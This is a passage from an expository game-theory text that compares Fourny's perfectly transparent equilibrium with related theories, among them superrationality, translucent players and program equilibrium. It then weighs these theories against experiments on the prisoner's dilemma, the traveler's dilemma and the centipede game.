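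Pauschitz and colleagues have begun to look for suitable payoffs by training a neural network to assign them in the standard experiment, where each physicist has two possible measurements, each with two results. A hidden variable changes at random from run to run, and the PTE determines the result of each run. Over many runs, the results closely match the quantum statistics and exceed Bell's limit. But the network learned from those same statistics, starting from a formula modeled on Bell's original paper, so the match shows only that payoffs can be found for this experiment. A real test would be to learn payoffs from one experiment and use them to predict the results of another.

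## Related assumptions: identical reasoning, leaked choices and readable programs

Several other theories give up unilateral deviations but make different assumptions about what would have happened if a player had chosen otherwise. Most of them allow several outcomes, so comparing them with Fourny's theory helps identify which of his assumptions produces uniqueness.

### Identical reasoning

Hofstadter published his theory of superrationality in *Scientific American* in 1983. It applies to symmetric games, in which all players choose from the same strategies and swapping the players' positions swaps their payoffs. With two players, this means $u_1(s,t)=u_2(t,s)$. The prisoner's dilemma and chicken are symmetric.

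Hofstadter begins with a claim about reasoning, which Fourny quotes: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." Players in identical positions will therefore choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are those on the diagonal of the matrix, where everybody uses the same strategy. Each of these outcomes pays all the players equally, so they agree about which is best. Each player picks

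$$s^*=\arg\max_s\,u_i(s,\dots,s).$$

Hofstadter discussed variants of the prisoner's dilemma, and Fourny extended the rule to all symmetric games.

Fourny proves that if a symmetric game has a PTE, it is Hofstadter's outcome. The rounds of removal apply equally to all players, so if an outcome survives, the outcome in which the players have swapped strategies survives too. Since at most one outcome survives, swapping must leave it unchanged, and all the players must be using the same strategy. If another outcome in which all the players use the same strategy had a higher payoff, it would be better for everybody, which is impossible because the PTE is Pareto-optimal.

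Fourny states the theorem for any number of players but assumes there are no ties. But a symmetric game with three or more players always has ties, because Row's payoff stays the same when two of her opponents swap strategies. The proof still works for such a game if exactly one outcome survives, since any outcome better for everybody would also survive.

The converse of the theorem is false. In chicken, Hofstadter's outcome is for both drivers to swerve, but there is no PTE.

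There are 12 symmetric games with two players, two strategies and no ties, not counting games that differ only in the names of the strategies. Nine of them have a PTE. The other three are chicken and two versions of the battle of the sexes. One of those two versions could describe two people whose phone call has dropped.

| | Column calls back | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row calls back** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
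| **Row waits** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Superrational players both call back and get 1 each, although each would do better if only one called. Hofstadter's outcome is therefore not always Pareto-optimal.

Hofstadter dealt with cases like this by letting everyone choose at random with the same probabilities. In his example, 20 people cannot communicate, and one of them wins a billion dollars if exactly one sends a telegram. If each sends one with probability 1/20, they succeed about 38 percent of the time, which is the best they can do while reasoning identically.

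### Leaked choices

Halpern and Pass suppose that a player's change of mind might leak out, and they do not require the players to reason identically. In their example, two firms are deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small gain $r$, and being sued costs a larger amount $p$, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the other firm might hear of it.

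Suppose a firm expects the other not to sue, but thinks that its own decision to sue would leak with probability $\varepsilon$ and that the other firm would then sue too. Suing would bring $r-\varepsilon p$ on average and not suing brings 0, so the firm does better not to sue if $\varepsilon p>r$. If being sued costs 50 times what suing gains, a chance of a leak above 2 percent is enough.

Halpern and Pass call players like these translucent. Their general theory allows any belief about how the others would respond to a change of strategy, as long as the others would still be rational. They call the assumption common counterfactual belief of rationality. To define it, let $R_i$ be the event that player $i$ is rational given her beliefs, including her beliefs about what would happen if she switched. Let $B_i^*(E)$ be the event that she believes $E$ would hold whichever strategy she switched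 to. Starting from $R_i^0=\Omega$, define

$$R_i^{k+1}=R_i\cap B_i^*\Big(\bigcap_{j\ne i}R_j^{k}\Big).$$

The assumption holds in a world that belongs to $R_i^k$ for every player $i$ and every $k$. In such a world, each player is rational, believes that the others would still be rational if she switched, believes that they would still believe this about one another, and so on.

The intersection covers only the players other than $i$, the player who switches. Halpern and Pass leave $i$ out because she could not believe that she would be rational whatever she did unless all her strategies were rational given her beliefs. Fourny includes her, which is one reason he needs layers of worlds.

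The matching procedure deletes strategies. A strategy $s$ is minimax-dominated if some other strategy $s'$ pays more at its worst than $s$ does at its best:

$$\min_t u_i(s',t)\;>\;\max_t u_i(s,t).$$

No belief about the other players' responses could justify choosing a minimax-dominated strategy. A player can justify any other strategy by expecting the most favorable response to it and the least favorable response to every alternative. Halpern and Pass prove that the strategies consistent with their assumption are exactly those that survive repeated deletion of minimax-dominated strategies. If they also assume that a player's switch to another strategy would not change the others' choices or beliefs, they get the same strategies as under ordinary common belief in rationality.

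The order of deletion does not matter here, unlike in Fourny's procedure. Deleting strategies cannot raise a remaining strategy's best payoff or lower its worst. If $s'$ dominates $s$ but is deleted first, the strategy that dominates $s'$ also dominates $s$.

### What happens to mutual defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can yield a payoff of 2 and defecting guarantees only 1, so neither strategy is minimax-dominated. All four outcomes survive, even those in which one player gets 0, because a player may cooperate, wrongly believing that the other will too.

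Halpern and Pass then also assume that the players know one another's actual strategies. The remaining outcomes are those that are individually rational in the game left after the deletions. At least one always remains, because each player could use the strategy that secures their maximin payoff in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain.

Mutual defection survives because Halpern and Pass do not assume that Row would have been rational if she had cooperated. Cooperating could have been a mistake that got her 0, so she is right to defect. Adding the assumption that Column would have known she was cooperating does not rule out mutual defection, because he could then have defected and got 3. To rule it out, Fourny must assume that the player who deviates is rational too.

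Even without that assumption, the theory can rule out more outcomes than individual rationality does. In a game from Halpern and Pass, two players each announce a whole number, here from 1 to 3. Both get the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the player with the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so the theory eliminates 1. Then 2 yields at most 2, while 3 yields at least 2.5, so the theory eliminates 2 and only 3 remains. The second elimination removes the outcome in which both announce 2, even though that outcome is individually rational: each player gets 2, and neither can guarantee more than 1.5.

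### Why several outcomes usually remain

A game from Fourny is more typical. Row picks A, B or C, and Column picks D, E or F. The table marks which outcomes each step of minimax deletion removes.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 5 (step 1) | 2, 3 (step 1) | 4, 1 (step 1) |
| **B** | 3, 2 (step 2) | 6, 6 (survives) | 9, 7 (survives) |
| **C** | 5, 4 (step 2) | 7, 8 (survives) | 8, 9 (survives) |

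Row gets at most 4 from A and at least 5 from C, so A is eliminated. Column then gets at most 4 from D and at least 6 from E, so D is eliminated too. Nothing else can be eliminated, and four outcomes remain.

If deviations are unilateral, Column never plays E, because F gives him a higher payoff against both B and C. Row then plays B, and the outcome is (9, 7). If deviations need not be unilateral, Column can justify playing E if he expects Row to play C, which gives him 8, and believes that if he had switched to F, she would have found out and switched to B, leaving him with 7.

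Adding knowledge of strategies removes only (6, 6), because Row can now guarantee 7 by playing C and Column can guarantee 7 by playing F. The same three outcomes remain after two rounds of Fourny's procedure. His third round removes all three, so this game has no PTE. With (6, 6) eliminated, B guarantees Row 9 and E guarantees Column 8, and no outcome gives both players that much.

Minimax domination is demanding because the worst payoff of one strategy has to exceed the best payoff of another. Suppose that two players have three strategies each and that all pairs of rankings without ties are equally likely. The chance that a given player has no minimax-dominated strategy at the start is 27/35. The chance that neither player has one, so that the procedure deletes nothing, is the square of this, about 60 percent.

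### When the PTE is ruled out

Fourny's assumptions can select an outcome that Halpern and Pass rule out, even though his assumptions seem stronger. Fourny (2017) found that this happened in a little over 8,000 of a sample of about 12 million three-by-three games, or about one in 1,500. He found no such cases among two-by-two games.

His example is the game in which the order of removal changed the result. The table shows when minimax deletion removes each outcome.

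| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 (step 1) | 2, 2 (step 1) | 3, 4 (step 1) |
| **Middle** | 4, 5 (step 2) | 6, 8 (step 3) | 7, 9 (step 3) |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 (step 2) | 8, 3 (step 4) | 9, 7 (survives) |

1. Top pays Row at most 3 and middle pays her at least 4, so top goes.
2. Left now pays Column at most 6 and right pays him at least 7, so left goes.
3. Middle now pays Row at most 7 and bottom pays her at least 8, so middle goes.
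4. Center now pays Column 3 and right pays him 7, so center goes.

The survivor is (bottom, right), but the PTE is (middle, right), which step 3 removes.

The two procedures differ because Fourny removes single outcomes, while Halpern and Pass remove whole strategies. Fourny's first round removes (bottom, center) but keeps (middle, center), so Column can then reject (bottom, right). Minimax deletion can remove (bottom, center) only by removing a whole row or column. It keeps that outcome until the last step, so center never guarantees Column more than 3.

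Halpern and Pass's answer seems easier to defend in this game. Bottom gives Row at least 8 unless Column plays left, and he has no reason to play left once both players have ruled out top. Fourny's Row settles for 7 because, with one step less of reasoning, Column might have responded to bottom with left, giving her 5. The next step rules out that response. Fourny could reply that the same step also rules out (bottom, right), which makes bottom impossible, but then Row has no alternative to middle.

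This disagreement cannot arise in symmetric games. If $s^*$ is Hofstadter's choice and $v$ is any other strategy, then

$$\max_t u_i(s^*,t)\;\ge\;u_i(s^*,s^*)\;\ge\;u_i(v,v)\;\ge\;\min_t u_i(v,t).$$

So $v$ does not minimax-dominate $s^*$. We can delete strategies for both players at the same time, which keeps the game symmetric, so the argument applies again at every step. Hofstadter's outcome therefore always survives minimax deletion, and so does the PTE of a symmetric game, which is the same outcome. The last three terms also show that Hofstadter's outcome gives each player at least the worst payoff of every strategy, so it is individually rational.

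### How likely a leak has to be

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) uses more specific beliefs to explain cooperation. In its prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by a larger amount $b$. Suppose Row intends to cooperate and thinks Column will cooperate with probability $\beta$. She also thinks that if she changed her mind, there is a probability $\alpha$ that he would notice and defect.

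Cooperating brings her $\beta b-c$ on average. Defecting saves the cost but lowers the chance that Column cooperates to $(1-\alpha)\beta$, so it brings $(1-\alpha)\beta b$. She does at least as well by cooperating if

$$\alpha\beta b\ge c.$$

If the benefit is five times the cost and Row is 80 percent sure that Column will cooperate, a 25 percent chance of being noticed is enough for her to cooperate. With $\alpha=0$, deviations are unilateral again, and she defects. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, she always cooperates, as she would under Fourny's assumptions.

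Capraro and Halpern also define a translucent equilibrium, which they describe as closely related to individual rationality. A later version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (2016), notes that this equilibrium implicitly assumes common belief in this kind of rationality. Translucent equilibrium excludes the outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma in which only one player cooperates.

Fourny describes the concept as a weaker version of individual rationality. To find each player's threshold, we list the worst payoff of each strategy and take the second-lowest. With two strategies, the second-lowest is also the highest, so the test is the same as individual rationality. With more strategies, it can be much weaker. In the three-by-three game where (D, A) is the PTE, the thresholds are 1 for Row and 2 for Column, and six of the nine outcomes pass, while only three are individually rational.

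This description is hard to reconcile with Capraro and Halpern's definition of rationality. One of the six outcomes, (D, B), gives Row a payoff of only 1. If she correctly expected that outcome, she would know that F guarantees her 5, whatever Column noticed, so she would not play D. On either reading, every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium and every PTE is a translucent equilibrium, because they are all individually rational.

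Nan Rong and Halpern proposed a more demanding concept, the perfect cooperative equilibrium. Each player's threshold is the most they could get if the other always gave a best response to their choice, and an outcome passes if it gives both players at least their thresholds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to defect, so both thresholds are 1, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection pass. In chicken, the best response to going straight is to swerve, so both thresholds are 3 and no outcome passes, just as in the second round of Fourny's procedure. Rong and Halpern's variant lowers both thresholds by the same amount until an outcome passes, which in chicken is the one where both swerve. The variant requires payoffs that can be compared between players, and Fourny's payoffs are only ordinal, so they can't be compared this way.

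### Readable programs

While a leak gives the other player some information about a choice, Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, from 2004, makes the players' choices completely visible. Each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Two programs form an equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own program.

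Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Row submitted any other program, Column's program would defect, and Row would get at most 1.

A similar construction works for other outcomes. Each program plays its part in the chosen outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise uses the strategy that holds the other player's payoff down as far as possible. Tennenholtz proved that this can sustain every individually rational outcome. (In games like matching pennies, the programs must be able to toss coins, and what a player can guarantee must be calculated with coin tosses allowed.) Programs can therefore sustain both mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and any outcome except the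 crash in chicken.

So a game can have several possible outcomes even when the players are fully transparent about what they have chosen. If Row had submitted a different program, Column's program would have read it and might have acted differently, but Column would still have submitted the same program. Deviations are therefore unilateral at the level of programs. In Fourny's theory, by contrast, Column would have foreseen Row's different choice and chosen rationally.

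Another difference, Halpern and Pass point out, is that a program can make a threat that would hurt its own side if carried out. In the game of announcing numbers, two programs can sustain the outcome in which both announce 2 by announcing 1 to any program they don't recognize. A player who deviates then gets at most 1.5, and so gains nothing by deviating. But the player who carries out the threat gets only 1, when announcing 2 or 3 would have guaranteed 1.5. Under common counterfactual belief of rationality, no player would expect Column to carry out such a threat, so this outcome does not survive.

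Requiring identical code also makes cooperation fragile, since one extra space makes both programs defect. Later researchers found more robust programs. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied one that cooperates if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, two such programs cooperate even if their code differs in unimportant ways.

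Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of the simulated copies cooperates immediately. That result then passes back up the chain, so both programs cooperate. If Row instead submits a program that defects with probability $q$, Column's program cooperates with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)q$. With the usual payoffs, she gets on average

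$$2-q(1-2\varepsilon),$$

which is less than 2 whenever $q>0$ and $\varepsilon<1/2$.

These programs make cooperation easier, but they don't rule out mutual defection. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because no program can get a payoff above 1 against an opponent that always defects. In 2025, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the simulation approach to a wider range of equilibria, which takes it further from uniqueness.

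Players could also submit programs that calculate the PTE, play it against any program that does the same, and punish any other program. Since the PTE is individually rational, these programs would form an equilibrium whenever the PTE exists and the punishment is severe enough. But this would be one equilibrium among many, and players would have no reason to choose it just because they can read each other's programs. Fourny leaves open how to modify program equilibrium to match his assumptions exactly.

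Correlation between the players' choices does not guarantee a unique outcome either. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, the players receive related signals before they choose. In chicken, a traffic light could show green to one driver and red to the other, and both would do well to obey. Either driver could get the green light, so more than one outcome is possible. But each driver still assumes that the other would have obeyed the light regardless of their own choice. Players who reason this way would not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever signals they received.

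### Improving on backward reasoning

In 2009, Richard Shiffrin, Michael Lee and Shunan Zhang proposed the joint-selfish-rational equilibrium, a theory for games played in turns. To motivate it, Shiffrin imagines someone who plays both sides of a game and, between moves, takes a drug that erases short-term memory. The player knows that the same person makes every decision, but cannot make the decisions together.

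Fourny describes the method as starting from the subgame perfect equilibrium and searching the tree for outcomes that are better for the players. In the assurance game, for example, backward reasoning gives Peter and Mary 0 each. Both would prefer the outcome in which he trusts her and she keeps faith, which gives them 1 each, as in the PPE.

The method agrees with the PPE in many games but not all. One difference is that players can still use an outcome as a possible deviation after eliminating it. The starting point may also matter. In the game where Peter can split two dollars or let Mary decide who gets both, backward reasoning gives an equal split. No other outcome is better for both of them, so a search for joint improvements should stop there, but the PPE gives Peter both dollars.

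Fourny thinks that Shiffrin's method is vulnerable to the backward induction paradox, because it relies on what players would do at nodes that play never reaches. It is also slow to compute in games with many players. By 2020, Shiffrin was revising it because some of its predictions were unsatisfactory in practice.

### The assumptions compared

The table compares the main theories for simultaneous games. "Known strategies" means that the players know one another's actual choices.

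| Theory | If one player had chosen differently | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Does an outcome always survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium in pure strategies** | The others would have chosen the same as before | Both defect | One goes straight and the other swerves (two outcomes) | No |
| **Individual rationality** | The others might have done anything | Both cooperate or both defect | Any outcome but the crash | Yes |
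| **Superrationality** | The others would have made the same choice as that player | Both cooperate | Both swerve | Yes, but only symmetric games qualify |
| **Common counterfactual belief of rationality, with known strategies** | The others would still have been rational | Both cooperate or both defect | Any outcome but the crash | Yes |
| **Translucent equilibrium** | The others might have noticed and changed their choices | Both cooperate or both defect | Any outcome but the crash | Yes |
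| **Program equilibrium** | The others' programs would have read the new program and responded | Both cooperate or both defect | Any outcome but the crash | Yes, if programs can toss coins |
| **PTE** | Everyone, including that player, would still have been rational and known the outcome | Both cooperate | None | No, and at most one survives if there are no ties |

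## How people play the games in which the theories disagree

Fourny suggests that his assumptions describe some real people. He argues that people who sincerely believe that others correctly anticipate everything they do are less likely to betray anyone, whether or not the belief is true. People often cooperate where Nash reasoning would lead them not to, but they could have many reasons for that. It would be better evidence if people cooperated more when their choices were more likely to be predicted.

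### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983, Hofstadter asked 20 friends to play a prisoner's dilemma by post and telephone. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against each of the other 19. For each pair, *Scientific American* paid each player $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Hofstadter's letter told the friends not to confer and to aim only to make as much money as possible for themselves. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints the letter and reports the replies.

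By Nash reasoning, each player should defect, and if all had done so, each would have got $19. Hofstadter hoped the players would see that the same reasoning must lead them all to the same answer, and so cooperate for $57 each. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

Fourny's theory agrees with Hofstadter about a prisoner's dilemma between two people. But here one move had to serve against everybody, and if we treat the experiment as a single game with 20 players, it has no PTE:

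1. Defecting guarantees $19. A cooperator gets that much only if at least seven others cooperate, so the remaining outcomes have either no cooperators or at least eight.
2. Cooperating now guarantees $21, which removes the outcome in which everyone defects.
3. Defecting now guarantees $51, because at least eight others cooperate. Cooperators get that much only if there are at least 18 of them.
4. Defecting now guarantees $91. No cooperator can get more than $57, so no outcome is left.

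The same thing happens with three players and these payoffs. So the experiment tests superrationality, but Fourny's procedure makes no prediction about it.

The friends' reasons are more informative than the count. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because nothing he did would affect anybody else's choice. Dan Dennett, Charles Brenner and Chris Morgan cooperated, but none of them mentioned being predictable. Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Morgan tossed a coin.

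Scott Buresh came closest to the reasoning Hofstadter wanted. He assumed that everybody went through the same mental process he did. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he guessed that a third of the others would cooperate. He then worked out that defecting would pay him about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. Buresh used his own thinking to predict the others' choices but still regarded those choices as fixed. A person can therefore believe that people are predictable without believing, as Fourny's cooperators do, that the prediction would have changed along with the choice.

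### When the other player's choice is known

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found a way to separate kindness from a belief in dependent choices. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), they compared what people do when they know the other player's choice with what they do when they don't. Eighty participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer for points they could exchange for money. In a typical game, both players got 75 points if they cooperated and 30 if they defected, while a lone defector got 85 and left the other with 25. Participants faced a different opponent each time and got no feedback. They played each dilemma once without knowing the opponent's choice, once after learning that the opponent had defected, and once after learning that the opponent had cooperated.

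*Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle* (2018) lists the results beside those of a later experiment by Li and Taplin (2002), which used seven games. The results, converted into rates of cooperation, are as follows.

| | Opponent known to have defected | Opponent known to have cooperated | Opponent's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shafir and Tversky** | 3% | 16% | 37% |
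| **Li and Taplin (average)** | 18% | 23% | 28% |

Nash reasoning predicts no cooperation in any column. Perfect prediction implies cooperation in the last column, where the players choose simultaneously.

Altruism does not explain Shafir and Tversky's pattern. People who cooperate out of kindness, or to return a favor, should do so most readily after learning that the other person has cooperated. When they don't know the other's choice, they should cooperate at a rate between the 3 percent seen after learning of defection and the 16 percent seen after learning of cooperation. The actual rate was 37 percent, so at least 21 points need another explanation. Because the same people played all three versions, we can tell that in at least 18 percent of cases someone cooperated without knowing the other's choice but defected after learning it, whichever it was.

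Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's, although they know it can't. Many writers have treated the pattern as a violation of the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would defect on learning either choice, you should also defect without learning it. But the principle holds only if your choice is unrelated to the other player's, so someone who believes the two are related can consistently cooperate without knowing the other's choice and defect on learning it.

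Nasu and Maruyama (2026) read the results differently in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*. They object to treating people who don't know the opponent's choice as a mixture of people certain of defection and people certain of cooperation. If some have expectations in between, and those people defect less often, the results are consistent with ordinary probability theory. But this doesn't explain why uncertain people would defect less. Nasu and Maruyama prove that their model can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1, so matching the observed rates doesn't by itself support the model.

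The size of the effect is uncertain. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found it again when she asked players what they expected the other to do instead of telling them. But in Li and Taplin's experiment, the gap between the last two columns was only 5 points, and cooperation was highest under uncertainty in four of the seven games.

The choices people made when they knew their opponent's move are harder to reconcile with Fourny's theory of games played in turns. In its solution to the prisoner's dilemma, the first player defects and the second sees this and cooperates. Only 3 percent of Shafir and Tversky's participants cooperated after learning that their opponent had defected. This isn't an exact test, because the opponents were not moving first in a game with visible moves, but it gives no reason to expect people to cooperate as the theory's second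 player does.

Shafir and Tversky also gave participants a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 or nothing, depending on what a computer program had predicted from their earlier choices. About 65 percent took only the uncertain box. Taking only that box gives a higher expected score if the prediction varies with the choice and the program is right more than 54 percent of the time.

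So most people were willing to act as though a prediction already made depended on what they did now. But the instructions encouraged this by mentioning that most people who had taken one box had received the 250 points. A participant might simply have followed that record, as evidential decision theory recommends. And nobody told the participants in the prisoner's dilemma that their opponents could predict them.

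### The traveler's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the traveler's dilemma in 1994. An airline has damaged two travelers' identical luggage and asks each, separately, to claim an amount between a minimum $L$ and a maximum $H$. If the claims are equal, it pays each traveler that amount. Otherwise it treats the lower claim as the true value and pays the lower claimant that amount plus a reward $R$ and the higher claimant that amount minus $R$.

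Suppose $L=80$, $H=200$ and claims are in whole cents. If both players claim 200, either could claim 199 instead and get $199+R$, which is more than 200 whenever $R$ exceeds 1. The same reasoning applies to every lower pair of equal claims above 80. So for any penalty $R$ above 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum.

Fourny's procedure leads to the opposite end. Claiming $L$ guarantees $L$, so round one removes unequal claims unless the lower one is at least $L+R$, since the higher claimant would otherwise get less than $L$. A player who claims exactly $L+R$ then can't be undercut, because any surviving pair of unequal claims has a lower claim of at least that much. The claim guarantees $L+R$, which becomes the new threshold. In general the threshold in round $k$ is

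$$m^{(k)}=\min\{H,\;L+(k-1)R\}.$$

The payoff a player can guarantee rises by $R$ each time until no unequal claims are left. Claiming $H$ then guarantees $H$, and the only outcome left is for both players to claim the maximum. The game's ties do not stop the procedure here, and the PTE is $(H,H)$ for every positive penalty.

Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt tested the game with students in 1999, using these limits and six penalties. Each group played ten rounds under one penalty, in new random pairs every round, and kept its earnings. The table gives the average claim in the last five rounds.

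| Penalty and reward (cents) | Average claim | Nash equilibrium | PTE | Rounds of removal needed for the PTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 195 | 80 | 200 | 25 |
| **10** | 186 | 80 | 200 | 13 |
| **20** | 119 | 80 | 200 | 7 |
| **25** | 138 | 80 | 200 | 6 |
| **50** | 85 | 80 | 200 | 4 |
| **80** | 81 | 80 | 200 | 3 |

People play close to the PTE when the penalty is small and close to the Nash equilibrium when it is large. Neither theory explains this change.

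Supposing that people reason only part of the way to the PTE makes their claims harder to explain, as the last column shows. People do differ in how far they reason, as *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) found by varying the limits and the penalty without giving players feedback. But players hardly ever claimed anything near the PTE when the penalty was 80 and reaching it took only three rounds of reasoning, whereas they came close when the penalty was 5 and reaching it took 25 rounds.

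Repetition does not explain the result either. Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play the game only once, with claims from 180 to 300 cents. With a penalty of 5, about 80 percent claimed the maximum. With a penalty of 180, about 80 percent claimed the minimum, even though the PTE takes only two rounds in that game.

People seem to respond mainly to what they could gain or lose themselves. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied the two players' penalties independently, and the change in a player's own penalty accounted for the entire effect of changing both. Capra and colleagues explained their data with a model in which people make mistakes, but costly ones less often, and expect the same of others. When the penalty is 5 cents, failing to undercut the other player costs little.

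### The centipede game

The centipede game is the take-or-leave game with larger sums. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1992) had two players start with two piles of money, one of 40 cents and one of 10 cents. The first player could take the larger pile, leaving the smaller one for the other player, or pass. Each pass doubled both piles and gave the other player the same choice. If neither player had taken after four moves, or six in a longer version, the first player got the larger pile and the second player got the smaller one.

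Each player's payoffs in the four-move version come in the same order as in the five-dollar take-or-leave game, so both theories give the same answers for the two games. Under backward reasoning, the first player takes the 40 cents at the start. In the PPE, nobody takes, and the players get $6.40 and $1.60. The longer version adds two moves that repeat the pattern, so the first player still takes at the start under backward reasoning, while in the PPE both players still pass to the end and get $25.60 and $6.40.

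The participants were students in California who played about ten games each and never met the same opponent twice. The table covers 281 games of each version.

| Payoffs when the game ends (first player, second player) | Four-move version | Six-move version |
|---|---|---|
| **$0.40, $0.10** | 7% | 1% |
| **$0.20, $0.80** | 36% | 6% |
| **$1.60, $0.40** | 37% | 20% |
| **$0.80, $3.20** | 15% | 38% |
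| **$6.40, $1.60** | 5% (nobody takes) | 25% |
| **$3.20, $12.80** | – | 8% |
| **$25.60, $6.40** | – | 1% (nobody takes) |

McKelvey and Palfrey also ran 100 four-move games with all payoffs four times as large. Of these, 15 percent ended at the first move and 5 percent went to the end. Of all 662 games, 37 ended where backward reasoning predicts and 23 ended at the PPE. The other 602, or 91 percent, ended in between.

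The last move is the most direct test, because the second player can no longer hope to gain by passing. The second player passed in 23 of the 99 games that got that far. Someone who thought the first player would have foreseen a betrayal would pass, but so would a generous person, since in the ordinary four-move game giving up $1.60 at this point raises the first player's payoff from 80 cents to $6.40.

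McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results without assuming that players believe in prediction. They estimated that about 5 percent of players are altruists who always pass. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early on, because the opponent may be an altruist or may mistake them for one. They also have a reason to take the money before the end. The model fit the results reasonably well once it allowed for some mistakes by players.

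Later experiments with chess players gave conflicting results. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2009) found that 69 percent of chess players stopped at once, as did every grandmaster, and that students who faced chess players also came close to the backward solution. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff (2011) found that chess players almost never stopped at once, even though many of them reasoned backward correctly in another game. The students' behavior in the first experiment suggests that people choose whether to pass or take based on what they expect from the particular opponent. A theory that assumes perfect prediction does not allow for this.

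### Why the size of payoffs matters

The PTE depends only on the order of payoffs, so it can't explain why people cooperate more when cooperation is worth more. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), each participant played one of four prisoner's dilemmas once. The games differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. As this payoff rose, cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent, and participants also expected more cooperation from one another. The payoffs had the same order in all four games, so the PTE is to cooperate in each of them and the Nash equilibrium is to defect.

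With more than two players, a higher return can even eliminate the PTE. Suppose three people can each keep a dollar or contribute it, and each contribution pays every player 40 cents. If only two contribute, they get 80 cents each, less than the dollar they could have kept, so round one removes that outcome. The procedure then leads to everyone contributing. If each contribution instead pays 60 cents, two contributors get $1.20 each, so that outcome survives round one. The third player gets $2.20 in it, more than the $1.80 everyone gets if all contribute, and in the end no outcome survives. Real people, by contrast, contribute more when the return is higher, one of several regularities that Capraro and Halpern list in *Translucent Players*.

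In their own theory, a player fears that the other might notice a change of mind. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma then becomes easier to justify as its benefit grows relative to its cost, and as the chance $\alpha$ of being noticed rises. The theory also explains why people cooperate less once they learn the other's choice, since the other player can no longer react. On its own, it predicts that nobody cooperates with a player they know has cooperated, so the 16 percent who did must have had another motive.

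The traveler's dilemma shows what the theory adds. Suppose a player intends to claim 200 and believes that the other will claim either 200 or 80. If the player switched to 199, the other would notice with probability $\alpha$ and claim 80. Against someone who was going to claim 80 anyway, 199 and 200 earn the same, so only the case of an opponent who intended to claim 200 matters. Staying at 200 is at least as good if

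$$200\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)(199+R)+\alpha(80-R),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha\;\ge\;\frac{R-1}{119+2R}.$$

The required chance of being noticed is about 3 percent for a penalty of 5, 6 percent for 10, 12 percent for 20 and 28 percent for 80. (Capraro and Halpern print a looser condition for small $\alpha$, which can't be right because under it a player with $\alpha=0$ could stay at 200 when 199 pays more.) The player must also be confident enough that the other player will make a high claim to prefer 200 to the safe 80, and a larger penalty makes this harder too.

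If most people thought there was about a 10 percent chance of being noticed, high claims should collapse somewhere between penalties of 10 and 20 cents, and they did. The 10 percent figure comes from the same data it is supposed to explain, so it shows only that a weak belief in being noticed would be enough to produce this result. Fourny's players correspond to $\alpha=1$, and they would make high claims however large the penalty.

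### Other reasons to cooperate

Participants in these experiments usually play anonymously, often through computers, so their faces and voices can't reveal their intentions. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people still believe others can detect their intentions because faces and voices do give them away in everyday life. They cite research by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues showing that people overestimate how easily others can read their feelings and detect their lies, as well as findings that pictures of watching eyes make people behave better. However, two later meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) found no overall effect of such pictures on generosity.

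But people could also cooperate out of habit, without any belief about prediction. Those who have learned that cheating damages their reputation may keep cooperating in a laboratory where no one will find out. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared prisoner's dilemmas played once with dilemmas repeated a fixed number of times, to separate reputation from altruism. Playing once prevents people from building a reputation within the experiment, but it doesn't remove habits they formed outside it.

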